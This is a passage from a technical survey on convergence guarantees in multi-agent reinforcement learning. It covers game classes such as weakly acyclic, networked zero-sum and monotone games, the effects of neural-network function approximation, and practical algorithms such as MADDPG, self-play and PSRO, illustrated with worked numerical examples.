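A game is weakly acyclic if, from every deterministic joint policy, some sequence of single-agent switches ends at an equilibrium. In each switch, the agent moves to a best reply that improves on its current policy. Other sequences may cycle, and the game need not have a potential function. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Games* (2021) illustrates a game in which four joint policies form a cycle that the agents can always leave.

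Arslan and Yüksel (2015), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, gave a version of Q-learning that converges to equilibrium with probability 1 in these games. Each agent sees only the state and its own actions and costs. It learns Q-values over a long phase, during which it keeps its policy fixed apart from occasional exploratory actions. Because the other agents do the same, the environment is stationary during the phase and the convergence proof for single-agent Q-learning applies. At the end of the phase, an agent that could do better switches to a best reply with some probability and otherwise keeps its current policy.

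This reluctance to switch keeps the two boats from changing their behaviour together forever. Suppose each dissatisfied boat switches with probability 1/2. If both fish lightly or both fish heavily, there is a 1/2 chance that exactly one switches, which puts them in equilibrium. After ten phases, the chance that they are still out of equilibrium is about one in a thousand. The general proof works the same way. From any policy, the agents have at least some fixed positive chance of reaching equilibrium within a fixed number of phases, and they stay there once they reach it, so the chance of never reaching it is zero.

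But p can be tiny. Suppose the only route to equilibrium takes five switches, and at each one a particular agent must switch while nine others that also want to switch stay put. With the same probabilities, the chance of following this route is 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵.

All finite Markov potential games are weakly acyclic, as *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (2023) notes, and so are some zero-sum games. Matching pennies is not, because it has no deterministic equilibrium. Yongacoglu and colleagues point out that a game in which agents have a common interest may not be weakly acyclic either. For example, suppose two players each get 10 if they both choose C, lose 1 by choosing C alone, and otherwise play matching pennies with A and B. The same outcome is best for both, but their best replies can cycle forever among the four combinations of A and B.

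### Zero-sum games on a network

Another class extends two-player zero-sum games to many players. It consists of polymatrix games, described earlier, in which each player plays only with its neighbours on a network and uses the same action with all of them. The rewards of all players must always add up to zero, but two neighbours can both gain from their game if others lose.

In a one-shot game of this kind, any coarse correlated equilibrium gives a Nash equilibrium if each player instead randomises independently with its own overall probabilities. Suppose no player can gain more than ε over the correlated plan by committing to a fixed action. A player's reward from a fixed action depends on each neighbour's probabilities separately, so it does not change when the others drop their correlation. Each player therefore gains at most ε when everyone switches to independent policies. The gains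 must sum to zero, so with n players, no player can lose more than (n − 1)ε. No deviation from the independent policies can then gain more than nε.

The zero-sum condition is essential. In the coarse correlated equilibrium of the fishery described earlier, each boat fishes lightly 3/4 of the time. If the boats randomise independently with these probabilities, each would earn 5.25 by fishing heavily and 5 by fishing lightly, so these strategies are not a Nash equilibrium.

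In games with states, the argument also needs limits on who controls the transitions. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games* assumes that a single player controls the transitions in each state, though different states can have different controllers. Under this assumption, an ε-Nash equilibrium can be computed in time polynomial in 1/ε and the numbers of states, players and actions. The collapse can fail if two players jointly control the same state. *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (Park, Zhang and Ozdaglar, 2023) also allows a random draw to decide whose action determines the next state, provided that every possible controller is a neighbour of all the other players. In its theorem, dropping the correlation multiplies the error by up to (n + 1)/(1 − γ), which is 110 for ten players and γ = 0.9.

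These equilibria depend on time. Park and colleagues prove that stationary equilibria, even coarse correlated ones, are PPAD-hard to approximate to some fixed accuracy if the network contains a triangle or a chain of four players. The proof turns a hard two-player game into a zero-sum network game by adding an inactive player, as in the earlier argument about three-player zero-sum games. All other networks are stars, in which one central player faces everyone else, and fictitious play converges to a stationary Nash equilibrium in these.

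A group of attackers facing many computer users forms a star if the attackers act as one player and the users don't affect one another. The security of each target can change over time, provided that only the attackers' choices affect it. The two pursuers in the canyon fall outside the class because they can catch the prey only if both are at the exit it takes, and no sum of pairwise rewards can express this.

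### Monotone games and large crowds

The guarantees so far rely on a potential, on best replies or on payoffs that sum to zero, while those for monotone games rely on limits on how agents' gradients can change. In the notation used earlier for gradient play, a game is monotone if S, the symmetric part of the matrix J, has no negative eigenvalues anywhere. It is strongly monotone if every eigenvalue of S is at least some constant μ > 0 everywhere. If a strongly monotone game's gradients change by at most L times the distance moved, one gradient step of size h multiplies the squared distance to the unique equilibrium by at most 1 − 2hμ + h²L². Gradient play therefore converges from any starting point when h is below 2μ/L².

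The game with losses x²/2 + 10xy and y²/2 − 10xy belongs to this class. The agents have opposed interests in xy, but each agent's loss also has a convex term in its own variable. With h = 0.01, the squared distance to the equilibrium shrinks by about 1% per step. The saddle game is not in this class because its S has an eigenvalue of −1.

Finite games are rarely monotone. In a one-shot game, each agent's reward is linear in its own probabilities, so it has no curvature in them and the eigenvalues of S sum to zero. At least one eigenvalue is therefore negative, and the game is not monotone, unless they are all zero. That happens only if the agents' effects on one another's gradients are exactly opposite, which rules out almost all shared interests.

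Some games are monotone in the agents' actions but not in the parameters the agents adjust. If an agent's parameter θ determines its action x = χ(θ), a gradient step on θ moves x by the gradient with respect to x times χ′(θ)², so the agent moves too slowly where χ is flat. *Exploiting hidden structures in non-convex games for convergence to Nash equilibrium* (2023) notes that gradient descent-ascent can fail even when the hidden game, meaning the game over actions, is as simple as xy, and that earlier positive results covered only special two-player games. The paper develops a method that rescales the gradients to undo this distortion. The method requires knowing how the parameters determine the actions, and it can't help if the hidden game is not monotone.

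Games with many similar agents can also have this kind of structure. In a mean-field game, each agent responds to the distribution of the whole population, and a policy is an equilibrium if it is a best response when everyone uses it. Suppose N fishing crews choose among several grounds, and each ground gives a fixed reward minus the share of crews there. One crew changes the shares by 1/N, so an equilibrium calculated for infinitely many crews is a 1/N-Nash equilibrium for N crews. With 100 crews, no crew could gain more than 0.01 by switching. Because crowding lowers rewards, the game is monotone, and learning rules that average over time can converge. If crews instead preferred crowded grounds, they could gather at any ground, and the monotone guarantee would not apply.

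### Agents that are cautious and make mistakes

Smoothing the agents' choices can add the curvature that finite games lack. Suppose each agent chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(reward/τ), so a larger τ makes it choose worse actions more often. The agent then acts as if it received a bonus for randomness. In the fishery, this bonus makes the game strongly monotone once τ exceeds 3/4.

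In the harbour game, moving d from −0.01 to 0.01 changed each boat's equilibrium value from 2 to 0.01, which broke the contraction argument. With τ = 1, the value no longer jumps, because both boats dump about half the time in either case and each earns about 1. In the fishery, however, the only equilibrium with τ = 1 has each boat fishing heavily about 43% of the time and earning about 4.16, less than the 4.67 it earns in the randomised Nash equilibrium.

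The amount of smoothing needed here depends on the rewards. *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* (Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi, 2024) combines mistakes of this kind with risk aversion, meaning agents guard against variation in what the others do. It proves that if the agents are sufficiently cautious and error-prone, the resulting equilibria are tractable to compute in one-shot and finite-horizon games, whatever the rewards. The experiments used matching pennies and a small grid world. *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (2025) extends the approach to infinite discounted games with two players. When these equilibria replace Nash equilibria, the Bellman operator becomes a contraction and Q-learning converges.

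Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi argue that these equilibria also match how people behave in experiments, which makes them attractive for predicting human play. They are less attractive for designing strong agents, since each agent may be able to gain by making fewer mistakes.

### Starting close to a strict equilibrium

Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022), in *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria*, classify equilibria instead of games. An equilibrium is strict if any agent that changes its policy alone does worse. Strict equilibria are deterministic, and near one, the gradients push every agent toward it with at least some minimum strength. Giannou and colleagues prove that agents that start close enough to a strict equilibrium converge to it with high probability, even if they estimate their gradients from single episodes. With a small change to the projection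 step, which keeps the policies valid probabilities, the agents reach the equilibrium exactly after finitely many updates.

In the fishery, suppose boat 1 fishes heavily with probability 0.8 and boat 2 with probability 0.2. Gradient ascent on these probabilities with a step size of 0.1 reaches 1 and 0 in three steps, because this equilibrium is at a corner of the policy space and the gradients point toward it. This is consistent with the earlier finding that strict equilibria of general-sum games may repel learners, since those equilibria were interior points where all gradients are zero.

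The neighbourhood in which convergence is guaranteed can be extremely small. For two agents with two actions each, ten states and γ = 0.9, the formula of Zhang, Ren and Li gives a radius of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ times a measure of how much an agent loses by deviating. Giannou and colleagues also prove a slower convergence rate for a broader class of stable equilibria, but they note that non-strict examples in that class are hard to construct. The guarantee for strict equilibria doesn't apply to matching pennies or other games without deterministic equilibria. A strict equilibrium can also be undesirable. For example, both boats dumping in the harbour is a strict equilibrium when d is positive.

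### How much conflict, and can anyone check?

| Class | Conflict it allows | What a check requires |
|---|---|---|
| Potential | Any harm that the victim's own choice does not affect | Comparing every pair of policies, or a known sufficient condition |
| Near-potential | Any, but the error grows with α | An upper bound on α |
| Weakly acyclic | Any that leaves a route to a deterministic equilibrium | A map of best replies |
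| Networked zero-sum | Strong, but only in pairs, and with a fixed total | The rewards and transitions of each state |
| Monotone | Strong, but shared interests need enough curvature to offset them | The eigenvalues of S at every joint policy |
| Strict equilibrium | Any, if such an equilibrium exists | The equilibrium itself |
| Cautious, error-prone agents | Any | The agents' attitudes, not the rewards |

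In a one-shot game, a potential is easy to check. Any two agents with two actions each produce four outcomes, which form a loop when one agent changes its action at a time. A potential exists exactly when the deviating agents' gains sum to zero around every such loop. In the fishery, the gains are 1, −2, 2 and −1, which sum to zero. In a game with states, the test has to cover infinitely many randomised policies. Guo and colleagues write the search for a small α as a linear program with infinitely many constraints and solve it approximately, which requires a full model of the game.

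Deciding whether a game is weakly acyclic has been called an open problem. Listing all deterministic policies is possible in principle, but the number of combinations grows from about a million for two agents with ten states and two actions each to about 10³⁰ for ten agents. Networked zero-sum games are easier to recognise because Park and colleagues give necessary and sufficient conditions that can be checked one state at a time.

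All the tests on rewards need information that reinforcement learners usually lack before training. A designer who writes the rewards can sometimes give them the required structure. For example, adding a penalty to an agent's reward that depends only on the other agents' actions preserves a potential as long as no agent's actions affect the state transitions. If they do, an agent can change how often it incurs the penalty by steering toward other states, and the game may no longer have a potential.

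## What do neural networks add to the difficulty?

Most of the guarantees so far assume that each agent keeps a table with a separate number for every state and action. No computer could store such a table for Go, whose board has up to 3³⁶¹ (about 10¹⁷²) configurations. Agents in large games therefore use function approximation, usually a neural network that computes values or action probabilities for all states from one set of weights.

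Neural networks add three problems. First, value estimates can grow without limit, even when there is only one agent. Second, gradient learning on the weights can stall or cycle in a game that is simple in terms of action probabilities. Policy gradient for a single agent can also stall, but it does not cycle if the gradients are exact and the steps are small. Third, a function that represents an agent's values well against one set of opponents may represent them badly once those opponents change their policies, which doesn't happen when there is only one agent.

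### Value estimates that grow without limit

Q-learning updates its estimate for one state using its own estimate for the next, which is called bootstrapping. Temporal-difference (TD) learning does the same to estimate the value of a fixed policy. When the estimates are stored in a table, updating one doesn't change the others, but with function approximation the update can also change the estimate that the learner is bootstrapping from.

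An example that van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, use to explain the danger has two states and no rewards, so both true values are 0. The first state leads to the second, which almost always leads back to itself. The learner has one weight w and estimates the two values as w and 2w. An update at the first state with step size α gives

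w ← w + α(γ · 2w − w) = w + α(2γ − 1)w.

With a discount factor γ = 0.95 and a learning rate α = 0.1, the weight w grows by 9% per update, and by a factor of a thousand in about 80 updates. The Bellman operator is still a contraction here. It turns the estimates w and 2w into 1.9w and 1.9w, so the largest estimate shrinks. But the learner can't represent that pair, because its second estimate is always twice its first. If it raises the first to 1.9w, the second rises to 3.8w.

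An update at the second state reduces w by about 2%, so five such updates more than undo one update at the first state. A learner that follows the process visits the second state often enough for w to shrink to 0. The divergence therefore needs all three parts of what researchers call the deadly triad: function approximation, bootstrapping, and off-policy data, whose mix of states differs from the one the policy would produce. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), such failures occur because bootstrapping methods typically do not minimise any fixed objective. Even a single learner can therefore lack the objective that makes gradient descent converge.

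In *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that TD learning converges if the data are on-policy and the estimate is linear, meaning a weighted sum of fixed features. They measured errors by an average over states, weighted by how often the process visits each one. By this measure, the Bellman operator shrinks errors, and fitting the nearest linear function doesn't enlarge them. They also showed that for any other sampling distribution, learning diverges for some process and some set of features. Even when learning converges, the guarantee for the simplest version of TD allows an error of up to 1/(1 − γ) times that of the best linear fit, or 20 times with γ = 0.95.

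With a non-linear function, on-policy data are not enough either. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's second example has three states in a ring and no rewards. At each step the process stays put or moves to the next state with equal probability. The learner has one weight θ and estimates the value of state s as

V(s) = [a(s) cos kθ + b(s) sin kθ] e^(εθ),

where the numbers a(s) and b(s) make the three estimates trace a slowly widening spiral around zero as θ grows. Unrestricted TD updates would pull the estimates toward zero and also rotate them, because the ring passes influence in one direction. With γ = 0.9, the pull has strength 0.775 and the rotation about 0.39.

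A learner with one weight can only move along the spiral. Because the spiral is nearly circular, the pull toward the centre is almost at right angles to it and has little effect, while the rotation pushes the learner along the spiral. If the spiral winds in the direction of the rotation, the net push on θ is proportional to 0.39k − 0.775ε. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis for Two Time-scale TDC with General Smooth Function Approximation* (2021) tests this example with k = 0.866 and ε = 0.1, which make the push positive. So θ keeps rising, and the estimates roughly double with each turn. *Geometric Insights into the Convergence of Nonlinear TD Learning* (2019) points out that the same function converges to a local optimum if the environment is reversible, which removes the rotation.

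Tsitsiklis and Van Roy called their function somewhat contrived and left open whether ordinary neural networks could fail in the same way. The evidence that networks can diverge is stronger for off-policy data, since a linear function is the simplest kind of network. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) also cites observations of off-policy divergence with neural networks.

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested how often this happens. They trained variants of the deep Q-network, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network and a store of past experience, with 336 settings on 57 Atari games and three runs each. No true value could exceed 100. With plain Q-learning, 61% of runs produced estimates above 100, and many estimates passed a million. But no run diverged without bound, and the inflated estimates typically fell back below 100. Bootstrapping from a second copy of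 the network that changes only occasionally made learning more stable, while larger networks made it less stable.

Other learning agents make the data more off-policy, because stored experience depends on their old policies as well as the learner's own. Suppose a boat in the fishery has stored seasons in which the other boat fished lightly three-quarters of the time, but the other boat now always fishes heavily. In the stored data, heavy fishing earns 5.25 on average and light fishing earns 5, but they now earn 0 and 2.

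When interests are mixed, a small approximation error can cause a large error in the equilibrium value, and more data may not remove it. In the harbour game, a tiny change in the reward for dumping cut each boat's equilibrium value from 2 to almost nothing. A table's estimate of that reward becomes accurate with enough data, but a network that has to fit many states at once may always keep a small error. If that error has the wrong sign, an update based on the equilibrium passes an error of about 1.8 back to the preceding state (with γ = 0.9). The equilibrium value does not jump in this way when interests are fully shared or fully opposed.

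### Simple games that become complicated in the weights

A network also changes the shape of the functions whose gradients the agents follow. In matching pennies, a player's expected reward is linear in its probability of heads. If a network with weights θ produces that probability, the reward can have almost any shape as a function of θ. Matching pennies is then a hidden game in the sense used earlier.

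Players may have no equilibrium in fixed weights even if the hidden game has one. Suppose a single pursuer guards the canyon, and its network has one weight p between 0 and 1. The pursuer goes north with probability p², goes south with probability (1 − p)², and otherwise waits in the middle, where it catches nothing. For any prey policy, the chance of a catch is convex in p, so the pursuer's best weight is 0 or 1. At either weight the pursuer always goes to the same exit, so the prey's best response is to take the other one. The pursuer would then do better with the opposite weight, so no combination of p and a prey policy is an equilibrium.

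The hidden game does have an equilibrium, in which the pursuer goes each way half the time. The pursuer can play it if its network can output any three probabilities, or if it picks a weight of 0 or 1 at random before each game. A single agent doesn't have this problem, because some weights always get arbitrarily close to the best return its network can achieve.

*Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras, 2019) analyses gradient play in hidden zero-sum games. Suppose each player has two actions, and player 1 plays heads with probability f(θ) and player 2 with probability g(φ), where θ and φ are their network weights. Player 1's update is the gradient of f multiplied by a number that depends only on how far g is from its equilibrium value. Player 1's weights can therefore only move forward or backward along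 the path they would follow if the player tried to play heads more often. The same holds for player 2, so the motion reduces to the two numbers f and g, however many weights the networks have.

They proved that if the steps are infinitesimal and both tracks pass through the equilibrium probabilities, f and g cycle forever. The proof finds a quantity that never changes during learning. In matching pennies, if each player's probability is a sigmoid (S-shaped) function of one weight, this quantity works out as a constant plus half of

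1/(f(1 − f)) + 1/(g(1 − g)).

Players who start at f = 0.9 and g = 0.5 therefore keep swinging between 0.1 and 0.9. With finite steps and sigmoid functions, the quantity never falls, so the players cannot settle at the equilibrium. With infinitesimal steps, the averages of f and g over time converge to the equilibrium, but a network with averaged weights may not produce these average probabilities.

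Players in matching pennies cycle even without neural networks, but networks add points where learning stops although a player could do better with other weights. Suppose player 1 wins when the coins differ, and its probability of heads has a local maximum of 40% as a function of its weights. Player 2 wins when they match, and its probability of heads has a local minimum of 10%. If both start nearby, player 2 leans toward tails because player 1 does, player 1 responds by playing heads more often, and learning stops at 40% and 10%. Player 1 then loses 0.16 per round on average, although it would win 0.8 per round with weights that always produce heads. Flokas and colleagues proved that such points can attract a set of starting weights with positive volume, so random starting weights can lead to them with nonzero probability.

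### Networks wide enough to behave like tables

A learner stalls at a false resting point because of the chain rule. The gradient with respect to the network's weights is the gradient with respect to its outputs multiplied by the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The weight gradient is at least σ times as long as the output gradient, where σ is the Jacobian's smallest singular value. At the false resting point in matching pennies, σ is 0 and the weight gradient vanishes, even though each player could still gain by changing its output.

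A network with very many hidden units and random initial weights avoids this. With high probability, some small change in its weights can produce any small change in its outputs, so σ starts above zero. Each weight needs to move only a little during training, so σ stays above zero, and gradient descent behaves much as if it were adjusting the outputs directly.

Arguments that treat the network as almost linear in its weights also help with value estimates. *Temporal-difference learning with nonlinear function approximation* (2019) scales up the function's output so that the weights hardly have to move. Even the spiral example then converges, because the learner covers such a short stretch of the spiral that it is almost straight. In *Local Optimization Achieves Global Optimality in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2023) report that Liu and co-authors proved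 a global guarantee in 2019 for one agent using a slightly modified form of PPO, a popular method that limits how much each update changes the policy. When neural networks represent both the policy and the Q-values, the distance from the best return shrinks as 1/√K over K iterations.

The multi-agent extensions mostly cover agents with a common goal. Zhao and colleagues proved that a version of PPO converges to the best joint policy when all agents share one reward. The agents update one after another, and each chooses its action based on the actions of the agents before it. Each policy computes a linear score for every action and turns the scores into probabilities, so the proof does not cover deep networks.

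In *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* (2018), Zhang, Yang and colleagues allowed agents to have different rewards, but all the agents maximised the average of those rewards and exchanged estimates with their neighbours. Their convergence proof requires linear value functions. *Distributed Neural Policy Gradient Algorithm for Global Convergence* (2025) gives a global convergence guarantee with neural networks, for agents that also communicate with their neighbours and share one objective.

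In *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025) gave what they describe as the first such guarantee for two opposed players that are both two-layer networks. The players take turns updating, starting from suitable random weights. The hidden game must be strongly convex in one player's outputs and strongly concave in the other's, which a penalty on large outputs can ensure. A weighted combination of the two players' Nash gaps serves as a potential function. It falls quickly enough that the weights stay in the region where σ is safely above zero, and the players converge exponentially fast to an equilibrium. The theorem assumes that an equilibrium in the weights exists.

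It also needs very wide networks, with the number of hidden units growing as n³/d, where n is the number of training inputs and d is the size of each input. With 1,000 inputs of 100 numbers each, this is about ten million hidden units, ignoring constants, and about a billion weights in the first layer. For ordinary minimisation, the width only has to grow in proportion to n. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis note that practitioners typically use deep networks with layers of fixed width, and often train one side almost to its best response before updating the other. They leave games with more players or without opposed rewards to future work.

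Using wider networks can't make general mixed games easy to solve. A network that can output any action probabilities can play every one-shot game, including the two-player games where Nash equilibria are PPAD-hard to find. A guarantee that wide networks quickly reach a Nash equilibrium in every mixed game would therefore imply that P equals PPAD. This barrier doesn't apply to mixed games with helpful structure, such as a potential. For those games, the theorems above neither prove such a guarantee for neural networks nor give a counterexample.

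### What the function class must contain

Even if the optimisation worked, the agents would still need enough data, and the theorems that bound how much they need rely on strong assumptions about the function class. For a single agent, a common assumption is completeness, which means that applying the Bellman operator to any function in the class gives a function that is also in the class. With several agents, the Bellman operator for agent i depends on the others' policies, so completeness has to hold for every policy the others might use during learning.

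Requiring the function class to represent the result of the Bellman operator for all possible policies defeats the purpose of function approximation. Suppose agent i's values are linear in d features, and in each of 1,000 states another agent's choice affects agent i's reward. If the other agent changes its choice in one state, the result of the Bellman operator changes only in that state. These 1,000 changes are linearly independent, so the linear class needs at least 1,000 features to represent them all. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) call such a game "essentially tabular" in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency*.

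Two papers from 2023 therefore require linearity only for a limited set of policies. Wang and colleagues require it for policies that pick the action with the highest linear score. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space* (Cui, Zhang and Du) requires it for the policies that its algorithm has to evaluate. In both models, each agent's features describe only the state and its own action, which avoids the exponential growth of earlier methods that approximated the values of joint actions.

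Both algorithms rely on policy replay, which stores past policies instead of past data. In each round, the agents use a mixture of their old policies to reach a wide range of states, collect fresh data there, and compute new policies and values backward from the last step. This handles the non-stationarity caused by changes in the other agents' policies and in the value estimates that each agent bootstraps from. Because the agents collect new data for every fit, these policies and estimates stay fixed while an agent fits its values.

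The table compares how many episodes the two papers prove are enough to reach a coarse correlated equilibrium with error ε, ignoring constants and logarithms. Here m is the number of agents, H the number of steps, d the number of features and A the number of actions per agent.

| | Cui and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Episodes** | m⁴H¹⁰d⁴/ε⁴ | m²H⁶d⁴A⁵/ε² |
| **With m = H = d = 10, A = 5 and ε = 1** | 10¹⁸ | 3 × 10¹⁵ |
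| **Features that fit only approximately** | Covered | Not covered |

Wang and colleagues' bound is the smaller of the two with five actions per agent but the larger with 20, because it grows steeply with the number of actions. Both bounds are too large to be useful as practical estimates, but they are polynomial in the number of agents and don't depend on the number of states.

Neural networks rarely fit anything exactly, so results that allow for approximate features matter. Cui and colleagues prove that the error in the final equilibrium grows only in proportion to the error of the features. They also show that in potential games, agents with linear features can learn an approximate Nash equilibrium, using an algorithm in which each agent computes a best reply by solving a single-agent problem.

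*Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) extended the linear model to agents that guard against errors in the transition probabilities, and *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) applied the same model to imitation learning. So recent theorems cover neural networks in games with a common goal or two opposed players, and linear features in general-sum games, but not neural networks in general-sum games.

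Wang and colleagues have a second algorithm for function classes beyond linear ones. Each agent keeps a probability for every policy in its class and raises the probabilities of policies that do well against the other agents. The algorithm needs polynomially many episodes if the class is complete and has a bounded Bellman-Eluder dimension, a measure of how hard exploration is. This result covers linear-quadratic games, but it doesn't show that deep networks meet these conditions, and an agent couldn't keep a probability for every setting of a network's weights.

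The algorithm also reaches a weaker equilibrium, in which no agent gains by switching to another policy in its class. Wang and colleagues construct a game where each class contains every policy that depends only on the state and step. Agents can satisfy the equilibrium condition exactly in this game, yet one of them could still gain at least H/4, where H is the number of steps, by using a policy that depends on the history. With ten steps and rewards between 0 and 1, that is a gain of at least 2.5 out of a possible 10. Agents that train networks without memory against one another could therefore appear to be in equilibrium and still lose heavily to an opponent with memory.

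## How well do the algorithms used in practice work without a proof?

Since no theorem covers neural networks in general-sum games, practitioners judge their algorithms by experiment. The best systems have beaten expert humans at team video games and multiplayer poker. But wins against particular opponents do not show that a policy is close to equilibrium. One well-known policy later lost over 98% of its games to an agent trained with the same method and less compute.

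### A critic that sees every action

*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu et al., 2017) introduced MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient). Each agent i has an actor network μᵢ, which chooses an action from the agent's own observation oᵢ, and a critic network Qᵢ. The critic estimates the agent's return from the actions of all n agents and from information x, which can include every agent's observations. The critics are needed only during training, so trained agents can act on their own observations alone. Because each agent has its own critic, the agents' rewards can conflict.

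The agents learn from a store of past experience. For each stored step, the critic moves its estimate Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, aₙ) toward the target

y = rᵢ + γ Qᵢ′(x′, a₁′, …, aₙ′), where aⱼ′ = μⱼ′(oⱼ′).

Here Qᵢ′ and μⱼ′ are slowly updated copies of the networks, while x′ and oⱼ′ are the next observations. The actor then moves its weights θᵢ in the direction

∇μᵢ(oᵢ) · ∂Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, aₙ)/∂aᵢ, evaluated at aᵢ = μᵢ(oᵢ),

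where the first gradient is with respect to θᵢ. The critic estimates how the return would change if agent i acted slightly differently while the others did the same as before, and the actor shifts its action accordingly.

The critic's extra inputs remove one source of non-stationarity. In the fishery, a critic that receives both boats' choices can learn the reward for each combination once, and what it learned stays valid when the other boat's policy changes. The transition probabilities given both choices also stay fixed.

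Access to all the agents' actions also reduces noise. Suppose n agents receive a reward of 1 if they all choose action 1 and 0 otherwise, and each starts by choosing at random. Lowe and colleagues show that the simplest policy gradient estimate from one episode points in a useful direction with probability 2⁻ⁿ, because the reward is otherwise zero. With ten agents, this is about once in a thousand episodes.

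None of this proves convergence. The target y contains the other agents' policies at the next step, so the value of future play still drifts as they learn. The critic is also a neural network that learns from old data, and such estimates can diverge even with one agent. Even a perfect critic would not guarantee convergence. In one round of matching pennies there is no future to estimate, so a perfect critic is just the reward table, and actors that follow its gradient circle the equilibrium.

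In *Addressing Rotational Learning Dynamics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sidahmed and Chavdarova (2024) trained MADDPG for 60,000 episodes on repeated rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies, and the policies eventually moved away from equilibrium. The agents reached near-equilibrium policies when they added a correction called lookahead to the training. Lookahead saves a snapshot of all the networks, trains for k steps, and then moves the networks part of the way back toward the snapshot.

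In the circling game from earlier, gradient play with a step size of 0.1 takes about 31 steps to reach the opposite side of the equilibrium. If lookahead then moves the agents halfway back to the snapshot, they end up 9% as far from the equilibrium as they started. After a full turn of 63 steps, they are on the same side as the snapshot but further out, so moving halfway back leaves them 18% further away than at the start. Sidahmed and Chavdarova use several nested levels of averaging, with different values of k, and found that three levels worked best. The known guarantees for lookahead require the game to be monotone.

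### What the MADDPG experiments showed

The best-known result in Lowe and colleagues' paper comes from a fully cooperative task. A speaker sees which of three coloured landmarks is the target, and a listener has to go to it. After 25,000 training episodes, the listener reached the target in 84.0% of episodes when the agents used MADDPG and in 32.0% when each agent independently ran DDPG, the single-agent algorithm that MADDPG extends. The DDPG listeners learned to ignore the speaker and move to the middle of the landmarks.

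The results on mixed tasks are less clear-cut. In one task, three slow predators chase a faster prey, and the table gives the average number of times they touch it per episode.

| | MADDPG predators | DDPG predators |
|---|---|---|
| **MADDPG prey, 30% faster than the predators** | 11.0 | 10.3 |
| **DDPG prey, 30% faster** | 16.1 | 9.4 |
| **MADDPG prey, twice as fast** | 0.202 | 0.298 |
| **DDPG prey, twice as fast** | 0.405 | 0.321 |

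Lowe and colleagues highlight that MADDPG predators touched DDPG prey 16.1 times, while DDPG predators touched MADDPG prey 10.3 times. This comparison changes the algorithm on both sides at once. Against MADDPG prey, switching the predators from DDPG to MADDPG raised the count only from 10.3 to 11.0. When the prey was twice as fast, MADDPG predators did worse than DDPG predators against MADDPG prey. The experiments used only three random seeds, so small differences like these may be noise.

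Lowe and colleagues also found that rewards in their competitive tasks could oscillate strongly as agents adapted to each other, and that agents could overfit to the opponents they trained with. To counter this, they gave each agent several policies and picked one at random for each episode. In a task where one adversary tries to reach a goal that two other agents are hiding, an adversary with several policies stayed at the goal for 5.55 frames on average, compared with 4.25 for an adversary with one policy.

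### Self-play and a bad equilibrium for teams

In self-play, a policy learns by playing against itself or its own earlier versions. Researchers have used the method since the backgammon program TD-Gammon in the 1990s. In two-player zero-sum games, the average policy is guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium if the learner uses a no-regret rule. Xu and colleagues show that this guarantee fails for teams, using the game described at the start, in which all zeros is the only global equilibrium and all ones is a local one.

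Suppose each team has N = 10 players, who each choose 0 or 1. If neither team is all zeros, a team's score is its number of ones minus the other team's. An all-zeros team beats any other team and wins e = 0.1 for each opponent who chose 1, or C = 1 against a team of all ones.

When all players start by choosing at random, a player who chooses 1 instead of 0 earns the team an extra point in almost every case. Choosing 0 is better mainly when all nine teammates also choose 0, which has a chance of 1/512. On average, 1 looks better than 0 by about 0.99 points, so every player starts to choose 1 more often. This makes nine zeros less likely still, which makes 1 look even better.

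Xu and colleagues prove that learners cannot escape this loop if, at the start, the chance that a player's teammates all choose 0 is at most

1/(N + 1 + 2C + e) = 1/13.1 ≈ 0.076.

The chance of 1/512, about 0.002, is far below this threshold. To exceed it, each player would have to start by choosing 0 about 75% of the time. The theorem covers any rule that keeps raising the relative probability of an action that has always looked better so far, including multiplicative weights and fictitious self-play, which mixes in past versions as opponents. If the players start with random probabilities, the chance of missing the good equilibrium approaches 1 as N grows, because the chance that all the teammates choose 0 shrinks exponentially while the threshold shrinks only about as fast as 1/N.

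In this game, learners converge smoothly to an equilibrium, but any opposing team that coordinates can beat them. In team matching pennies, by contrast, learners leave the only equilibrium.

### Training against a growing set of opponents

The main alternative to self-play is policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, which Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. It keeps a set of complete policies for each player and treats choosing among them as a small one-shot game:

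1. Each player starts with one random policy.
2. The algorithm simulates every combination of the stored policies and records the average rewards in a table.
3. A solver finds a mixture over the stored policies, such as a Nash equilibrium of the table.
4. Each player trains a new policy with reinforcement learning as a best response to the others' mixture, which stays fixed.
5. The algorithm adds the new policies to the sets and returns to step 2.

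Because the opponents don't change during step 4, each player faces an ordinary single-agent problem. Suppose there are two players, the solver finds a Nash equilibrium of the table, and the best responses are exact. If neither new policy improves on the current mixture, that mixture is an equilibrium of the full game. With finitely many policies, the process eventually reaches this point, though it may have to list all of them first, as it does with the three moves in rock-paper-scissors.

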